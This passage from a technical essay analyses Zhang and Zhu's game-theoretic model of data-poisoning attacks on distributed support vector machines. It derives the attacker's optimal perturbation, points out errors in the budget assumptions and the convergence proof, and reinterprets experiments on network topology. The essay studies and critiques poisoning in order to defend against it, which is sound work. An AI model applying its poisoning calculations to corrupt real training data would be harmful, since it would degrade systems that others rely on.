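To see why this might be legitimate, suppose that a fixed classifier misclassifies some sample at the attacked node. That sample already has a positive hinge loss, so moving it further to the wrong side raises its loss by the full $|w^T\delta|$. By using the whole budget on this sample, the attacker can raise the node's loss by the largest value that $w^T\delta$ can take.

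If the budget limits the total length of the moves, the attacker gains nothing by spreading it over several samples. Moving a sample by $\delta_n$ raises its hinge loss by at most $|w^T\delta_n|$, and these amounts add up to no more than a single move using the whole budget would achieve. The best attack then raises the loss by exactly the amount in the simplified problem. This amount doesn't depend on the labels because the budget allows a move in either direction. The attacker shifts a faulty motor's reading towards the healthy side, or a healthy motor's reading towards the faulty side, and the loss grows equally in both cases.

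### The attacker's best reply

Because the cost $\|\delta_v\|_0$ jumps whenever an entry stops being zero, it is difficult to optimise. Zhang and Zhu replace it with the $\ell_1$ norm $\|\delta_v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The attacker now pays for the size of a change. For a given classifier, each attacked node presents the attacker with a separate problem:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\sqrt{C_\delta}}\ V_aC_l\,w^T\delta-C_a\|\delta\|_1 .$$

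Zhang and Zhu solve this numerically in every round of training, but a short calculation gives the answer directly. The attacker should give each entry of $\delta$ the same sign as the corresponding weight. A change of size $d_j$ in measurement $j$ then earns $V_aC_l|w_j|d_j$ and costs $C_ad_j$. It is worth making only if $|w_j|>C_a/(V_aC_l)$. Let

$$m_j=(V_aC_l|w_j|-C_a)_+$$

be the net gain per unit of change, or zero if the change would not pay. The attacker wants to maximise $\sum_jm_jd_j$ while the vector $d$ has length at most $\sqrt{C_\delta}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $d$ should point in the direction of $m$. If $m$ is not zero, the best reply and its value are

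$$\delta_j=\sqrt{C_\delta}\,\operatorname{sign}(w_j)\,\frac{m_j}{\|m\|},\qquad \sqrt{C_\delta}\,\big\|(V_aC_l|w|-C_a)_+\big\| ,$$

where the absolute value and the positive part apply to each entry. If $m$ is zero, the attacker does nothing.

Suppose a classifier has weights 4, 5 and 0.5, with $V_aC_l=1$, $C_a=1$ and $C_\delta=9$. Then $m=(3,4,0)$, which has length 5, and the attacker's best reply is $\delta=(1.8,\,2.4,\,0)$. This raises the loss by $4\times1.8+5\times2.4=19.2$. Subtracting the attack penalty of $1.8+2.4=4.2$ leaves a net gain of 15, which matches the formula's value of $3\times5$. The attacker ignores the third measurement because its weight of 0.5 is below the threshold of 1.

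The attack changes the training procedure only by adding the term $V_aC_l\delta_v$, with a zero in the intercept's position, to the vector $f_v$ at each attacked node. In each round, the attacker first responds to the current weights, and then the nodes update their classifiers and exchange them. Zhang and Zhu call this a "Game of Games" because the attacker at each node needs only that node's parameters.

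### Robustness as regularisation

The simplification comes from work on ordinary SVMs without a network. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, asked which classifier has the smallest hinge loss if someone may move the training samples by a total length of $c$. They proved that, for samples that no boundary separates, this problem is the same as minimising

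$$c\,\|w\|+\sum_n[\,1-y_n(w^Tx_n+b)\,]_+ .$$

The term $c\|w\|$ is a regularisation term, a penalty on large weights. Such penalties are usually meant to keep a classifier from fitting chance patterns in the training data. Xu and colleagues show that the penalty is also exactly the protection a learner needs against a limited amount of tampering. Its form depends on how the budget measures a change. If the budget limits the total length of the moves, the penalty is on the length of $w$, and if it measures each move by its largest entry, the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights.

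An ordinary SVM penalises $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ rather than $c\|w\|$, but Xu and colleagues note that the two are interchangeable once the constants are adjusted. If the SVM's solution is $w_0$, then $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ and $\|w_0\|\,\|w\|$ have the same gradient there, so the corresponding tampering budget is $c=\|w_0\|/C_l$. In the vibration example, the readings were 0 and 1 for a healthy motor and 2 and 5 for a faulty one, and the SVM with $C_l=0.1$ had $w=0.4$ and $b=-1$. The budget is $c=0.4/0.1=4$, so this classifier is the safest choice against an attacker who can move the readings by 4 units in total. The theorem excludes separable readings like these four, but a direct calculation confirms the result here. The attacker's best move is to lower the faulty reading of 2 to −2, which raises the total hinge loss from 1.6 to 3.2. The narrow classifier with $w=2$ and $b=-3$ has no loss on the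 true readings, but the same move raises its loss to 8.

Zhang and Zhu keep the term $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$, so their game adds a second penalty to one that is already there. Inserting the attacker's best reply and using the consensus constraints, as in the pooled problem, gives the learner's problem as

$$\min_{w,b}\ V\Big(\tfrac12\|w\|^2+C_l\sum_v\sum_n[\,1-y_{vn}(w^Tx_{vn}+b)\,]_+\Big)+V_a\sqrt{C_\delta}\,\big\|(V_aC_l|w|-C_a)_+\big\| ,$$

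if all attacked nodes have the same budget. With $C_a=0$, the last term is a plain multiple of $\|w\|$. The resulting classifier is then one that an unattacked network would have found with a smaller $C_l$, as long as its weights are not all zero.

### A defence or a forecast

For a single node with the four vibration readings, $C_l=0.1$, no cost for the attacker and a budget that allows a total movement of 4, the extra penalty is $0.4|w|$. The weight at the saddle point falls from 0.4 to 0.2. A learner who fears tampering can compute this classifier from the true readings as a precaution. If the learner instead suspects nothing, and the attacker has lowered the faulty reading of 2 to −2 before training, the node trains an ordinary SVM on the readings 0 and 1 for the healthy motor and −2 and 5 for the faulty one, and again obtains $w=0.2$.

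This agreement follows from the definition of a saddle point. The classifier $r^*$ is the best choice against the attack $\delta^*$, so ordinary training on the altered data leads to it. It also has the smallest loss under the worst attack, so a cautious learner would choose it in advance. Zhang and Zhu (2018) use both interpretations. They describe their algorithm as inherently secure because it takes the attacker's goal into account, and in their experiments they attribute the same classifier's errors to the attacker. If the readings are genuine, however, those errors result from the learner's precaution.

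As a defence, the method requires the learner to know an unrealistic amount. The penalty appears only at attacked nodes, and its size depends on $V_a$, $C_\delta$ and $C_a$. A learner who doesn't know which nodes are attacked would have to treat them all as attacked and accept a larger penalty everywhere. The algorithm also keeps the true readings $X_v$ at each node and adds the attack separately through $f_v$. A node with poisoned data has only the altered readings, and a penalty computed from them protects against further tampering but doesn't undo the original changes.

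The saddle point predicts the training loss better than it predicts the errors. In the example, the training objective is the same for any intercept between −1 and 0, so the boundary can lie anywhere from 0 to 5 and may or may not still separate the healthy readings from the faulty ones.

An attacker can also cause errors without raising the training loss. In the earlier example with $C_l=10$, raising the faulty reading of 2 to 4 moved the boundary from 1.5 to 2.5, so the classifier would label a true reading of 2 as healthy. The training objective fell from 2 to about 0.22 because the altered readings were easier to separate. Zhang and Zhu describe an attacker who wants to increase classification errors, but their game rewards it for loss on the altered training data, so it would not choose this change. The saddle point therefore does not limit how much an attacker with the same budget could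 increase the risk.

### Where the simplification fails

The argument for the simplified problem required a budget on the total length of the moves. Xu and colleagues define which budgets qualify. The permitted set must include every attack that uses the whole budget on one sample, and it may include attacks on several samples only if the samples' shares of the budget add up to at most one. In 2015, Zhang and Zhu used such a budget, $\sum_n\|\delta_n\|\le C_\delta$. In 2017 and 2018 they changed it to the sum of squares, $\sum_n\|\delta_n\|^2\le C_\delta$, but kept the simplification and the proof. The appendix of the 2018 paper incorrectly states that the new budget belongs to the same class.

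Suppose that $C_\delta=1$, that each sample has one measurement with a weight of 1, and that we ignore the factor in front of the loss. In the simplified problem, the attacker can raise the loss by at most 1. But the attacker may also move two samples by $1/\sqrt2$ each, because the squares add up to 1. If both samples lie inside the margin or on the wrong side, the loss rises by $2/\sqrt2=\sqrt2$. With $N$ such samples, each moved by $1/\sqrt N$, it rises by $\sqrt N$. The simplified problem can therefore understate the increase in loss by a factor of up to $\sqrt N$, which is about 6 for a node with 40 samples and 9 for one with 80.

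The next table compares the budgets for $N$ samples that all incur a loss. It gives the largest possible increase in the hinge loss per unit of $\|w\|$, and the last column shows the value for four samples with $c=4$. Xu and colleagues warn against the budget in the last row, which lets the attacker move every sample as far as possible at once. A learner who guards against that will be too cautious if the real disturbances are smaller.

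| Limit on the moves | Largest increase | Four samples, $c=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths add up to at most $c$ | $c$ | 4 |
| Squared lengths add up to at most $c^2$ | $\sqrt N\,c$ | 8 |
| Each length is at most $c$ | $Nc$ | 16 |

For the vibration readings, the difference determines whether the attack makes the classifier useless. With $C_\delta=16$, the simplified problem allows a total movement of 4 and gives $w=0.2$. Under the budget as Zhang and Zhu state it, the attacker could raise both healthy readings by 1.5 and lower both faulty ones by 1.5, since the squares of these changes add up to only 9. The readings would then be 1.5 and 2.5 for the healthy motor and 0.5 and 3.5 for the faulty one, so both classes would have the same mean. With $C_l=0.1$, training the SVM on these readings gives $w=0$, and it assigns every reading the same label. In the simplified problem, the attacker would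 need $C_\delta=36$ to achieve this.

A learner can correct the calculation by replacing $C_\delta$ with $N_vC_\delta$ in the attacker's problem. The hinge-loss inequality used above ensures that the result is at least as large as the true worst case under the relaxed cost. It may overestimate that worst case when few samples are near the boundary.

The other condition was that the classifier misclassifies at least one sample at the attacked node. Zhang and Zhu assume in their proof that the samples are not separable, which guarantees this for every classifier. But the condition has to hold separately at each attacked node. A node that has observed only healthy motors never satisfies it, since labelling everything as healthy is correct for all its samples. Forero and colleagues tested such nodes by giving each one images of a single digit.

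At such a node, the simplified problem can overstate the damage. If every sample is classified correctly with a score of at least 3 in absolute value, the attacker has to change a score by more than 2 before the hinge loss rises above zero. The simplified problem counts those first 2 units as loss too. Xu and colleagues note that for separable data the penalty is still an upper bound on the extra loss, so a learner who uses it errs on the side of caution. Zhang and Zhu say that their algorithm converges without any assumption on the data, but this applies to the simplified game, which matches the original only for some data.

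### Paying for the number or the size of changes

Replacing the $\ell_0$ cost with the $\ell_1$ cost ensures that an equilibrium exists. With the $\ell_0$ cost, there may be none. The vibration readings give an example when $C_l=0.1$, $C_a=0.1$ and the attacker can move readings by a total of 4. Moving one reading by the full 4 units raises the loss term by $0.4w$ and costs 0.1, so the attack is worthwhile if $w$ exceeds 0.25. If the attacker does nothing, the learner chooses $w=0.4$, which makes an attack worthwhile. If the attacker makes the full move, the learner chooses $w=0.2$, and the attack is no longer worthwhile. A smaller move would cost just as much and achieve less, so no intermediate move gives an equilibrium and the two sides would keep reacting to each other.

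When the attacker is penalized by the size of its changes, the payoff is concave in $\delta$ and a standard minimax theorem applies. Zhang and Zhu use it to prove that the relaxed game has a saddle point, and note that it need not be unique. The term $\tfrac12\|w\|^2$ makes the weights unique, so only the intercept and the attack can vary. With $C_a=0.03$, the attacker in the example gains $0.1w$ per unit of movement and incurs a penalty of 0.03. At $w=0.3$ these amounts are equal, so the attacker is indifferent between all moves up to 4 units. If the attacker moves 3 units, $w=0.3$ is also the learner's best choice, so this move and $w=0.3$ form a saddle point.

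But the relaxed game can end very differently from the one Zhang and Zhu set out to study. With $C_a=0.03$ and a penalty by count, the attacker would move the reading by the full 4 units allowed and reduce the weight to 0.2. If 5 units were allowed, the weight would fall to 0.1. With a penalty by size, the weight stays at 0.3 under both limits, because the attacker gains nothing by moving the reading further at that weight.

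In a 2017 example, Zhang and Zhu generated readings in two clouds centred at $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, and let the attacker alter one of three nodes with a budget of $C_\delta=9{,}000{,}000$ and $C_a=1$. The attacker could thus move a reading by 3,000 units, although the centres are less than 3 units apart. The budget was supposed to rule out changes that are easy to detect, and this one would be. Changing one measurement by 3,000 units adds 1 to the attacker's penalty if the penalty is based on the number of altered measurements, and 3,000 if it is based on the size of the changes.

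Since $V_a=C_l=1$ in this example, an attacker penalized by the size of its changes alters a measurement only if its weight exceeds 1. The learner can avoid the attack completely with weights of 1 and 1 and an intercept of −4. That classifier puts the boundary midway between the clouds, where it should be, and the saddle point of the relaxed game should lie close to it. An attacker penalized by the number of changes would alter a measurement once its weight exceeded $1/3{,}000$. The safest classifier would then have weights close to zero, and its intercept would decide nearly every label.

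Zhang and Zhu report that the attacked classifiers failed to separate the two clouds, and that the attacked node had a much higher risk than the others. Neither result fits the saddle point of the relaxed game, where all nodes hold the same classifier. A likely reason is that the attacker's reply jumps from zero to the full 3,000 units when a weight crosses the threshold. This jump acts through $f_v$ and shifts the node's weights by hundreds of units in a single round, and the next reply pushes them back. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu kept $C_a=1$ in several experiments but used much smaller values in others, down to 0.001, where the threshold protects only very small weights.

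### Inconsistent weights on the losses

In Zhang and Zhu's work from 2015 and 2018, the factors multiplying the hinge losses also change between the original game and the simplified one. Every loss in the distributed SVM without an attacker has the factor $VC_l$. In the original game, losses have the factor $V_lC_l$ at honest nodes and $V_aC_l$ at attacked nodes. In the simplified game, every loss has the factor $VC_l$, but the attack term keeps $V_aC_l$. In 2017, Zhang and Zhu use $VC_l$ for every loss in both games, and the attack term in the simplified game still has the factor $V_aC_l$.

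These versions agree only if the attacker controls every node. With six nodes, one of them attacked, and $C_l=1$, the split factors are 5 for the honest nodes and 1 for the attacked one. A sample at the attacked node then counts one fifth as much as a sample elsewhere, as if the learner knew which node was attacked. The 2015 appendix keeps the split factors throughout the proof, but the simplified problem in the main text omits them.

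A learner unaware of the attack would give every node the factor $VC_l$. The attack term should then be $VC_l\,w_v^T\delta_v$, which is $V/V_a$ times as large as the term in the simplified problem. The simplified problem is therefore equivalent to this consistent version with the budget $C_\delta$ multiplied by $(V_a/V)^2$ and the cost $C_a$ multiplied by $V/V_a$. If one node out of six is attacked, the attacker effectively has one thirty-sixth of the stated budget and six times the stated cost.

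The factor also affects comparisons between attacks on different numbers of nodes. If the cost is zero and each attacked node has the same budget, the total penalty in the simplified game is $V_a^2C_l\sqrt{C_\delta}\,\|w\|$. Attacking two nodes instead of one therefore quadruples this penalty, when consistent factors would only double it.

In 2017, Zhang and Zhu also let the attacker choose which nodes to attack and divide a total budget among them, with a charge $h_v$ for each node attacked. They describe a trade-off between attacking more nodes and spending more of the budget at each. If $C_a=0$, the attacker has no reason to concentrate the budget under the best-reply formula. A total budget of 16 allows a move of 4 units at one node, or 2 units at each of four nodes, which adds up to 8. With consistent factors, spreading the attack doubles the penalty. In the simplified game, the factor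 $V_a$ makes the penalty eight times as large, and only the charges $h_v$ can keep the attacker from attacking every node.

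## Does the shape of the network change the damage?

An operator who cannot prevent every attack may still be able to choose how many nodes to use and which of them to link. From experiments published in 2018, Zhang and Zhu conclude that networks are safer when they have few nodes and many links, and when they are balanced, meaning that every node has the same number of neighbours. They also conclude that an attack does more harm at a node with many neighbours. In their 2017 paper, they recommend choosing the network accordingly, for example for wireless temperature sensors that control a building's air conditioning.

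The game between learner and attacker does not predict these differences. Most of them probably arise because the training algorithm cannot converge under attacks as strong as those in the experiments.

### What the experiments found

Zhang and Zhu used three data sets: artificial readings from two Gaussian classes, the Spambase collection of e-mails, and MNIST images of the handwritten digits 2 and 9. The Gaussian classes form overlapping round clouds centred at $(1,1)$ and $(3,3)$, with a variance of 1 in each direction. The constants $C_l$ and $\eta$ are both 1. The risks below are averages over 20 runs with different samples at each node.

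To compare networks of different sizes, Zhang and Zhu divided the same 180 training samples among one, three or six nodes and let the attacker control all of them. The nodes' attack budgets always totalled $10^5$ for the Gaussian data and the digits, and $10^{12}$ for the e-mails. The cost constant $C_a$ was 0.001. A network's degree is the average share of the other nodes that each node is connected to, so the six-node network with degree 0.4 is a ring.

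| Risk in % | One node | 3 nodes, all linked | 6 nodes, all linked | 6 nodes in a ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, no attack | 8.44 | 8.46 | 8.44 | 8.48 |
| Gaussian, attack | 41.74 | 42.15 | 43.59 | 44.20 |
| E-mails, no attack | 16.44 | 16.87 | 17.28 | 17.86 |
| E-mails, attack | 37.09 | 43.60 | 45.71 | 46.55 |
| Digits, no attack | 14.94 | 15.03 | 14.99 | 15.16 |
| Digits, attack | 44.32 | 45.26 | 46.34 | 46.85 |

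Without an attack, the network makes little difference to the risk, as expected from the equivalence with the pooled SVM. Under attack, the risk rises with the number of nodes for all three data sets. Removing links from the six-node network raises the risk by only 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points. Zhang and Zhu infer from the first column that a distributed SVM is more vulnerable than a centralised one if the attacker controls the whole system.

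In another experiment, the attacker controlled one of six nodes, each with 40 training samples. One network was a star, with five outer nodes linked only to a central one, and the other was a line. Both have five links and therefore the same degree, 0.33. Zhang and Zhu call the line balanced, although its end nodes have one neighbour and the others have two. The budget was $10^8$ for the Gaussian data and the digits and $10^{14}$ for the e-mails, with $C_a=0.01$.

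| Attacked node | Neighbours | Gaussian | E-mails | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of the star | 5 | 43.43 | 43.44 | 46.72 |
| Inner node of the line | 2 | 36.00 | 41.65 | 43.41 |
| Outer node of the star | 1 | 35.45 | 39.87 | 41.91 |
| End of the line | 1 | 28.12 | 36.62 | 33.48 |

The differences here are large. For the Gaussian data, the same attack budget raises the risk from 8.5% to 43% at the centre of the star and to 28% at the end of the line.

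Zhang and Zhu also varied the number of samples at the attacked node in a fully linked network of three nodes. When that node had 100 samples instead of 50, the risk under attack fell from 33.70% to 28.17% for the Gaussian data, from 37.78% to 33.68% for the e-mails and from 36.06% to 31.50% for the digits. But the risk without an attack also fell for the digits, from 18.50% to 15.67%, because the network had more data to learn from.

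### The saddle point does not depend on the links

With the attacker's best reply inserted, the game becomes a pooled SVM with an extra penalty on large weights. That problem contains all the samples, the number of nodes, the number of attacked nodes, the budget and the cost. It does not contain the links, and in the simplified form that Zhang and Zhu solve, it does not even matter which node is attacked. All four attacks on the star and the line therefore lead to the same problem. For the Gaussian data, dividing the objective by the number of nodes gives

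$$\tfrac12\|w\|^2+\sum_{n=1}^{240}[\,1-y_n(w^Tx_n+b)\,]_+ +\frac{10^4}{6}\,\big\|(|w|-0.01)_+\big\| .$$

Suppose each class has 120 samples. The class centres are $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$ apart, so increasing the weights from zero lowers the hinge losses by at most about $120\times2.83\approx339$ per unit of $\|w\|$. Above 0.01, the penalty rises by 1,667 per unit, so both weights stop at 0.01.

With such small weights, the intercept $b$ decides almost every label. Every $b$ between about −1 and 0.9 gives the same training objective, because all samples then lie inside the margin. The boundary passes between the two class centres only if $b$ is between −0.06 and −0.02. Most other values give nearly all readings the same label, for a risk of about 50%. The saddle point is therefore compatible with any risk from 8% to 50% under each of the four attacks.

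The differences in the second table must therefore come either from the intercept that training happened to settle on or from training that never reached the saddle point. If the intercept settled at a random value in this range, most runs would end near 50% and a few near 8%, so the results would vary by many percentage points from run to run. Zhang and Zhu report spreads of only 0.2 to 0.5 points for the Gaussian data. Training therefore probably did not reach the saddle point, unless it led to nearly the same intercept every time.

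A theoretical result for a related setting also suggests that the links alone should not affect the damage. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) derives error bounds for networks that train by gradient steps while an attacker changes labels. The bound does not depend on the links if the nodes simply average their neighbours' models, but it does if they use averaging rules designed to resist extreme values.

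### A gap in the convergence proof

Zhang and Zhu state that their algorithm converges to the saddle point for every network and every data set. They begin the proof by holding the attack fixed. They then define a measure of how far the exchanged parameters and the multipliers are from the solution, and show that this measure decreases until neighbouring nodes agree. This part of the proof is sound because a fixed attack only adds a linear term to the learner's problem.

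They then argue that the alternating procedure must converge to the equilibrium, because an equilibrium exists and the learner's training converges to the best reply to any given attack. This does not follow, because the attacker changes $\delta$ in every round, which moves the solution that the learner is approaching. The learner may get closer to each solution in turn without the procedure ever converging.

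A game with one weight and no data is enough to show the problem:

$$\min_w\ \max_{|\delta|\le R}\ \tfrac12w^2+w\delta .$$

The objective is convex in $w$ and linear in $\delta$, and the attacker's choices are bounded, so the game meets the conditions that Zhang and Zhu use to prove that a saddle point exists. The only saddle point is $w=0$, $\delta=0$. The learner's best reply to $\delta$ is $w=-\delta$. The attacker's best reply is $\delta=R$ if $w$ is positive and $\delta=-R$ if $w$ is negative. If the attacker starts with $\delta=R$, the learner chooses $w=-R$ and the attacker switches to $\delta=-R$. The learner then switches to $w=R$, and the attacker returns to $\delta=R$. This cycle repeats forever and stays the same distance from the saddle point.

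Other work on zero-sum games has found similar behaviour. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) gives the example of the objective $xy$, where simultaneous gradient steps fail to reach the saddle point at zero. *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent* (2019) notes that several standard learning methods move away from the equilibrium. It also lists modified methods with convergence proofs, such as the extragradient method, in which each player takes a trial step before the real one.

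In Zhang and Zhu's algorithm, the learner does not switch all the way to its best reply, because each node also stays close to its own previous parameters and those of its neighbours. This damping makes the cycle smaller but does not remove it. Suppose that every node has $d$ neighbours, that the attacker controls all of them and that they start with the same weight. With no data and no cost to the attacker, the training formulas reduce to

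$$w^{(t+1)}=\frac{2\eta d\,w^{(t)}-R\,\operatorname{sign}(w^{(t)})}{1+2\eta d},\qquad R=V_aC_l\sqrt{C_\delta}.$$

From almost any starting value, the weight ends up alternating between $R/(1+4\eta d)$ and its negative. With $\eta=1$, it alternates between $\pm R/9$ on a ring and between $\pm R/21$ in a fully linked network of six nodes. So the links can affect the result when the procedure does not converge, even though both networks have the same saddle point.

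Weak attacks need not cause cycles. In the earlier example with four vibration readings and a total movement of 4, the weight is still positive, at 0.2, when the attacker uses its whole budget. The attacker therefore has no reason to change direction, and both sides can keep their current choices. Cycles become likely when the full attack pushes a weight past the value at which the attacker would stop or reverse the attack.

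A learner can find the saddle point without alternating. The attacker's best reply adds a penalty that is convex and depends only on a node's own weights. Each attacked node could therefore include this penalty in its local problem, and the convergence proof for ordinary distributed training would apply.

### When training counts as finished

Zhang and Zhu treat training as converged when the average risk over the last 40 rounds changes by less than 0.00001. If $\rho_t$ is the risk in round $t$, this average changes from one round to the next by

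$$\frac{\rho_{t+1}-\rho_{t-39}}{40}.$$

If the rule applies to successive rounds, it only compares the current risk with the risk 40 rounds earlier and allows a difference of up to 0.0004. The six-node tests used 1,800 test samples, so one more error changes the risk by about 0.00056. The rule is therefore met as soon as the number of errors matches the number 40 rounds earlier.

A cycle that repeats every two rounds always passes after 41 rounds, however large its swings. Suppose the classifier for the Gaussian data alternates between $w=(3,3)$ with $b=-12$ and $w=(-1,-1)$ with $b=4$. Both have the correct boundary, but the second swaps the labels. Their risks are about 8% and 92%, so the moving average stays at 50%.

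The average of the two sets of parameters is $w=(1,1)$ with $b=-4$, which has a risk of 8%, so averaging the parameters can give a good classifier even when the average risk is poor. For zero-sum games, *Alternating Regret for Online Convex Optimization* (2025) describes guarantees that the players' average choices are close to an equilibrium if both players have low regret, meaning that no fixed choice would have served them much better in hindsight. *Solving Zero-Sum Games through Alternating Projections* (2020) points out that an analysis based on regret cannot distinguish a system that settles from one that cycles. A moving average of the risk cannot distinguish them either.

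### Three nodes and two clouds

The saddle point and the measured risks disagree most clearly in the three-node experiment from 2017. Zhang and Zhu let the attacker move readings at one node by up to 3,000 units, and the attacked classifiers failed to separate the two clouds. Each node had 80 samples. Without an attack, a pooled SVM trained on 240 such samples has weights of about 1.2 each. With $C_a=1$, as explained earlier, the saddle point should have weights close to $(1,1)$ and an intercept close to −4.

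The class centres are $\sqrt2$ from this boundary, and a normal distribution with variance 1 has 7.9% of its mass beyond that distance. The risk should therefore be about 8%, nearly the same as without an attack.

At the saddle point, an attack with a length of roughly 16 units is enough to keep the weights at 1. But the attacker is then indifferent between this attack and one of 3,000 units in the same direction, and as soon as the weights rise slightly above 1, it prefers the latter. If both weights are 1.2, its best reply is $\delta=(2121,2121)$. Suppose the attacked node is linked to both others. Its own samples can offset this attack by only about 360 per weight, because the training procedure limits the influence of each sample. The new weights are then

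$$\frac{-2121+360+5}{5}\approx-351 ,$$

where the 5 in the numerator is the pull towards the previous parameters. The attacker now reverses direction, and in the next round the weights jump to about 400.

A node that trained on altered readings would not react this way. Suppose the attacker moves a reading labelled $+1$ from $(3,3)$ to $(-2118,-2118)$. The node can remove most of the resulting loss by lowering its weights to around zero. Lowering them further to −351 gains nothing, because a hinge loss is never negative. In the simplified problem, however, the attack term $w^T\delta$ can fall far below zero, which favours increasingly negative weights.

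The simplified and original games are supposed to agree for each classifier once the attacker has chosen its best reply. They do not agree when the attack is fixed, and the alternating algorithm fixes the attack while the learner trains. Large swings in this algorithm are therefore weak evidence of how a network would respond to poisoned data.

The same problem affects other experiments. In 2018, Zhang and Zhu also attacked all three nodes of a fully linked network with a total budget of 7,500 and $C_a=1$. At the saddle point, the weights are about 0.37 each and the risk is again about 8%, but the attacked classifiers failed to separate the classes. In another experiment with $C_a=1$, they varied the number of samples at the attacked node. The risk at the saddle point should have been about 8% with either 50 or 100 samples, but the measured risks were 34% and 28%, respectively. An arbitrary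 intercept cannot explain these results, because with weights this large the training data determine the intercept.

### Why small networks had an advantage

Zhang and Zhu kept the total budget constant so that the attacker would have the same ability in every network. But dividing a squared budget among several nodes, as shown earlier, increases the total distance by which the attacker can move readings in the simplified game. A budget of $10^5$ at one node allows a move of 316 units. Divided among six nodes, it allows 129 units at each, or 775 in total. In general, if the attacker controls all $V$ nodes, the total is

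$$V\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{total}}}{V}}=\sqrt{V\,C_{\text{total}}} .$$

An attacker with the same total budget can therefore move readings $\sqrt6\approx2.4$ times as far in a six-node network as in a one-node network, which gives small networks an advantage before training begins.

The single node has no such advantage in the original game, where the attacker can spread its budget over many samples. Any changes that fit within six separate budgets also fit within one combined budget, so an attacker who controls the combined data can do everything it could do to the six nodes. It can also shift more of its budget to the most useful samples. The centralised SVM should therefore be at least as easy to damage as the distributed one. The simplified game reverses this comparison because it understates the attacker's power most at nodes with many samples.

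A 2017 comparison of four networks has a similar flaw. Zhang and Zhu attacked one node that held 80 samples in a three-node network, and two nodes that held 40 samples each in three different six-node networks, so the attacker could alter 80 samples in every network. But each attacked node had a budget of $5\times10^5$, which gave the attacker twice the total budget in the six-node networks. The penalty in the simplified game was also about twice as large there, relative to the rest of the objective. The three-node network did well, but it faced a weaker attack than the six-node networks.

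How the budget is split also explains part of the results of an experiment on how an attacker should choose its targets. With a total budget of $2\times10^8$ on the e-mail data, the attacker did the most damage by dividing it equally between two well-connected nodes. In the simplified game, an equal division between any two nodes gives a penalty $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ times as large as spending the whole budget at one node, and a larger penalty than an unequal division.

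The ring and the fully linked network of six nodes have identical budgets, so comparing them avoids this problem. The small advantage of the fully linked network fits the smaller swings calculated above for nodes with more neighbours. But the size of the swings alone does not explain the measured risks. The same calculation would give the fully linked network of six nodes smaller swings than the network of three, yet the six-node network had a higher risk for all three data sets.

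### Budgets far larger than the data

In all these experiments, the attacker could move readings much further than 2.83, the distance between the class centres. The next table gives the budgets for the Gaussian data. The last column shows how far the attacker could move every sample at a node if it spread the budget evenly.

| Experiment | Budget per attacked node | Longest move of one reading | Move of every reading |
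|---|---|---|---|
| Three nodes, all attacked | 2,500 | 50 | 5.6 |
| Six nodes, all attacked | 16,667 | 129 | 24 |
| Attacked node with 50 samples | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 141 |
| Three nodes, one attacked | 9,000,000 | 3,000 | 335 |
| Star and line | 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,581 |

Moving a sample from the centre of one class to the centre of the other uses 8 units of the budget, because the squared distance is $2^2+2^2$. Moving all 40 samples at a node of the star or the line would take 320 units, and the attacker had more than 300,000 times that much.

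For the digits, the attack budget is larger than any valid change. An MNIST image has $28\times28$ pixels with values from 0 to 255, so two images can be at most $28\times255=7{,}140$ units apart. The attacks on the star and the line allowed changes of up to 10,000 units. If Zhang and Zhu rescaled the pixels to a smaller range, the excess was even greater.

A node could find many such changes by checking whether its readings lie in a plausible range. The shape of the network may matter more, less or not at all when the attacker has to stay within that range. Zhang and Zhu varied the attacker's budget in a fully linked network of three nodes and found that small budgets had almost no effect on the risk. They did not compare different networks at small budgets.

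### How a disturbance spreads

The experiments show how a persistent disturbance at one node affects the others during training, though they do not measure the saddle point. In the star and the line, distance explains the results better than the number of neighbours. An outer node of the star and an end node of the line each have one neighbour, but attacking the star's outer node did much more harm. The other five nodes are on average 1.8 links away from the star's outer node and 3 links away from the line's end node.

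Attacking the centre of the star, which is one link from every other node, did the most harm for every data set. Attacking an inner node of the line, which is on average 1.8 or 2.2 links from the others depending on its position, had an effect similar to attacking an outer node of the star. These are only four cases, but the pattern is much the same for all three data sets.

The centre of the star also has more influence because the outer nodes receive parameters only from it. When an outer node is attacked, the centre combines that node's parameters with those of four honest neighbours before the disturbance reaches the rest of the network. Combining parameters with those of honest neighbours may also explain why adding links can help. In a fully linked network of six nodes with two under attack, each honest node has five neighbours, three of which are honest.

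A line slows the disturbance, but it also slows the exchange of honest information, so its advantage over the star does not show that balanced networks are safer in general. A node's data affect its own parameters in the first round, its neighbours' in the second, and those of nodes $k$ links away only in round $k+1$. Stopping training early could protect distant nodes from poisoned data, but these nodes would also miss what the honest nodes near the attack had observed.

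The networks recovered when the attack ended. In a fully linked network of six nodes, Zhang and Zhu started and stopped an attack on one node at different times. The risk rose quickly after the attack began and slowly returned to its original level after it stopped. This agrees with the theory because the altered node still sends the same parameters to all its neighbours and the multipliers still sum to zero. Once the attack term disappears, ordinary training resumes and leads to the pooled SVM. But in this experiment the true readings were still available. If an attacker has overwritten a node's records, training will not recover until someone restores or deletes them.

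A plausible explanation for why additional samples at the attacked node help is that they can oppose the attack term with more force. With a budget of $10^6$, that term has a length of 1,000 for the Gaussian data. The samples of one class at the attacked node can oppose it with a force of up to about 318 if the node has 50 samples in total, and up to about 636 if it has 100. Zhang and Zhu found in 2017 that adding samples to an attacked node helped more than adding them to an honest one, whose influence has to pass through the network first.

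More samples should help against real data poisoning too, as long as the attacker's budget stays the same. If the budget limits the sum of squared changes, an attacker who spreads it evenly over twice as many readings can move each one only $1/\sqrt2$ times as far. But if the attacker controls the sensor and can change every reading by the same amount, new samples from that sensor will be just as wrong as the old ones. Samples from honest nodes would then be more useful.

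If an attacker alters the stored readings once, before training, the arrangement of links does not affect the final classifier, because every connected network ends up with the same SVM as training on all the data in one place, altered readings included. The operator can still choose links that speed up training or keep the network connected if a node fails.

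## Flipped labels and what the attacker wants

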